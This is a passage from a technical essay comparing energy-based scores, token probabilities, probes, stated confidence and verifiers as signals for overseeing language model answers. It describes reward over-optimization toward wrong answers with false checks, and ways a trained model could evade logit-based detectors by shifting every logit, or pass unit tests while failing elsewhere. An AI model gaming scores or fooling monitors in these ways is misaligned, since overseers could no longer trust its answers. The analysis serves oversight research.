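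Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the two scores. The dedicated score depends on the activations, which are often similar for sentences with similar meanings, while the other score depends on the specific tokens. If training makes "yes" more probable at some point in a text, it takes probability from other possible words, including those with the same meaning. Local normalization does cause a problem here, but only if someone uses the text's probability to judge it.

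The remedy seems to work because it makes a separate judgement after reading the whole answer, and it doesn't require global normalization. Razin and colleagues also studied a third design, which asks the language model whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Their main conclusions about the dedicated score held for this design too, although an ordinary softmax produces the probability of "Yes".

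The advantage also has limits. In tests on general conversation, the dedicated score handled paraphrased and translated answers better than the score based on token probabilities, but they still reduced its accuracy. When the subject changed, for example from conversation to mathematics or code, the token-probability score did as well or better.

Another experiment shows that a model's probabilities can identify right answers without the model being able to produce them, so an inability to produce right answers doesn't explain the gap. The task was to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The score based on token probabilities ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the dedicated score's 98.0%, yet the model behind it never generated a correct route. This is compatible with Lin,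 Jaech and colleagues' theorem on satisfiability. The score measures how much a route's probability has changed from the original model, so a correct route can get a high score while remaining less probable than many wrong ones.

### Shared blind spots and the location of errors

A separate network isn't necessarily an independent check. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. A check that misses a fifth of errors at random lets 20 through. If 80 of the errors come from a myth that the check has also learned, it misses those 80 and a fifth of the other 20, for a total of 84. An energy-based model trained on the same text as the language model is likely to have learned many of the same falsehoods. An energy recovered from the language model's own logits is even less independent, because the same computation produced the answer.

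Independence can come from different training data, labels from people or programs, or information the writer didn't have, such as the result of running the code. In Fleming and Daw's model of human confidence, error detection likewise depends on a second signal that isn't perfectly correlated with the first. None of these sources requires a particular kind of normalization.

An overseer with a score for the whole text also needs a way to find the faulty part. The overseer could change one line at a time and see which change lowers the energy most, but in the proof about *n*, changing either of the two conflicting lines would remove the contradiction.

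Developers can instead use a score that shows where the reasoning probably went wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes CRM, a method that estimates at each step *t* the probability *h(t)* that reasoning goes wrong there, given that it was correct until then. The reward for the step is log(1 − *h(t)*). If the estimates for three steps are 0.01, 0.60 and 0.02, the rewards are −0.01, −0.92 and −0.02. Their sum is the log of the probability that the whole solution is correct, here about 0.39, and the second step accounts for most of the doubt. The method needs good estimates of *h(t)*, though, and the probes in Subhnil and colleagues' experiments had trouble locating fatal steps.

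### Training a model against the score

A score that works on ordinary answers may fail once a model learns to produce answers that score well, because the highest-scoring answers increasingly include ones that score higher than they should. This is called over-optimization.

The formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model shows how this happens. Suppose a learned score gives 1 to the right answer to 17 × 24 and 0 to a plain wrong answer, but mistakenly gives 2 to a wrong answer with an elaborate, false check. The original model writes these three kinds of answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.899 and 0.001. The table shows how the optimal model changes as developers weaken the penalty *β*.

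| Penalty *β* | Right answer | Wrong answer with a false check | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 |

The average score rises throughout, while accuracy first improves and then collapses. The flaw would have been almost impossible to notice in the original model's answers, because it affects only one in a thousand of them. The same arithmetic applies whether the score comes from an energy-based model, a probe or a language model acting as a judge.

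Gladstone and colleagues' Energy-Based Transformers reported a mild version of this, in which choosing the lowest-energy prediction from a larger set of guesses sometimes gave a worse result. Training a model to produce low-energy answers would be a much more thorough search for such flaws.

Detectors that read the level of the logits are also vulnerable because a model can change that level without changing its probabilities. For example, a model trained to lower its Semantic Energy could add 100 to every logit at every step, which would lower its energy by 100 and leave its errors the same. Similar shifts could bring its spilled energy to zero. Minut et al. and Ma et al. tested their detectors on models that hadn't been trained to defeat them, so their results don't show how well the detectors would work on models that had.

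He and colleagues took their energies from a frozen model, partly because measures taken from the model being trained drift as it changes. They used the energy only to weight tokens during training, not as a reward. A frozen scorer prevents the model being trained from changing its score by adding a constant, but that model can still learn to write text that the scorer misjudges. To notice this, developers would have to compare the score with independently checked answers throughout training.

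### How the signals compare

The next table compares an energy-based model fitted to ordinary text with four alternatives. A verifier here is a separate model or program that judges a finished answer or step. The entries on training pressure come mainly from the reasoning above, because these studies rarely measured it.

| Signal | Tracks truth | Independence | Locates the error | Under training pressure | Cost of use |
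|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence energy | Only as far as typical text is true | Some, if a separate network computes it | No, unless its design includes steps | Any flaw becomes a target | One pass per finished text |
| Token probabilities | Moderately on short answers | None | Marks unlikely tokens, which may be correct | The model can become confident in its errors | Almost none |
| Probe | Well on familiar questions, less well on new ones | Some, through its labels | Poorly in current tests | The model may change the activations it reads | Almost none, but needs access to activations |
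| Stated confidence | From chance level to moderately | Little | Only if someone asks about each step | The model can learn to sound sure | A short extra reply |
| Verifier | Very well for a proof checker, otherwise as well as its labels allow | The most, with separate data or rules | Yes, if it checks steps | Resists only within what it really checks | From one pass to a full test run |

Verifiers are the most useful for oversight, but the category is broad. Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem is the one the user meant. Unit tests are weaker, because a model can write code that passes them and fails on every other input. A learned verifier fits the definition of an energy function and can be wrong in all the ways a learned energy function can. The two differ only in what developers train them to do.

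### The best case for energy models

An energy-based model has a built-in score for finished work. A next-token model also assigns every text a probability, but it computes each token's contribution without using the text that follows. An energy network can use the last line of a proof when it evaluates the second. If developers train it on correct and incorrect work, the same function could guide the writing and then give the overseer a score for the result, with no need to add a verifier later. Razin and colleagues' experiment with reworded answers supports part of this case, since the score based on the whole answer was far more robust.

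An energy score is less useful for checking a text when the system also used that score to write it. Such a system searches for low energy, so its text will usually have low energy even when it is wrong. Judging a greedy decoder by its token probabilities has the same problem. The score is most informative when the search fails. If the system can't find a low-energy solution to a Sudoku, the high energy of its best attempt is a useful warning that a fluent answer from a next-token model might not provide.

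There is little evidence for the rest of the claim. Kona has no published experiments, Deng and colleagues' energy distinguishes human text from machine text rather than true statements from false ones, and each of Gladstone and colleagues' energies scores only a single next token.

A fair test would give an energy-based model and a next-token model the same text, the same labelled solutions and the same amount of computation. The next-token model would also get a dedicated score like Razin and colleagues'. Researchers would compare how well each score detects errors in both models' work, including contradictions between distant lines. They would repeat the comparison after training both models to raise their scores.
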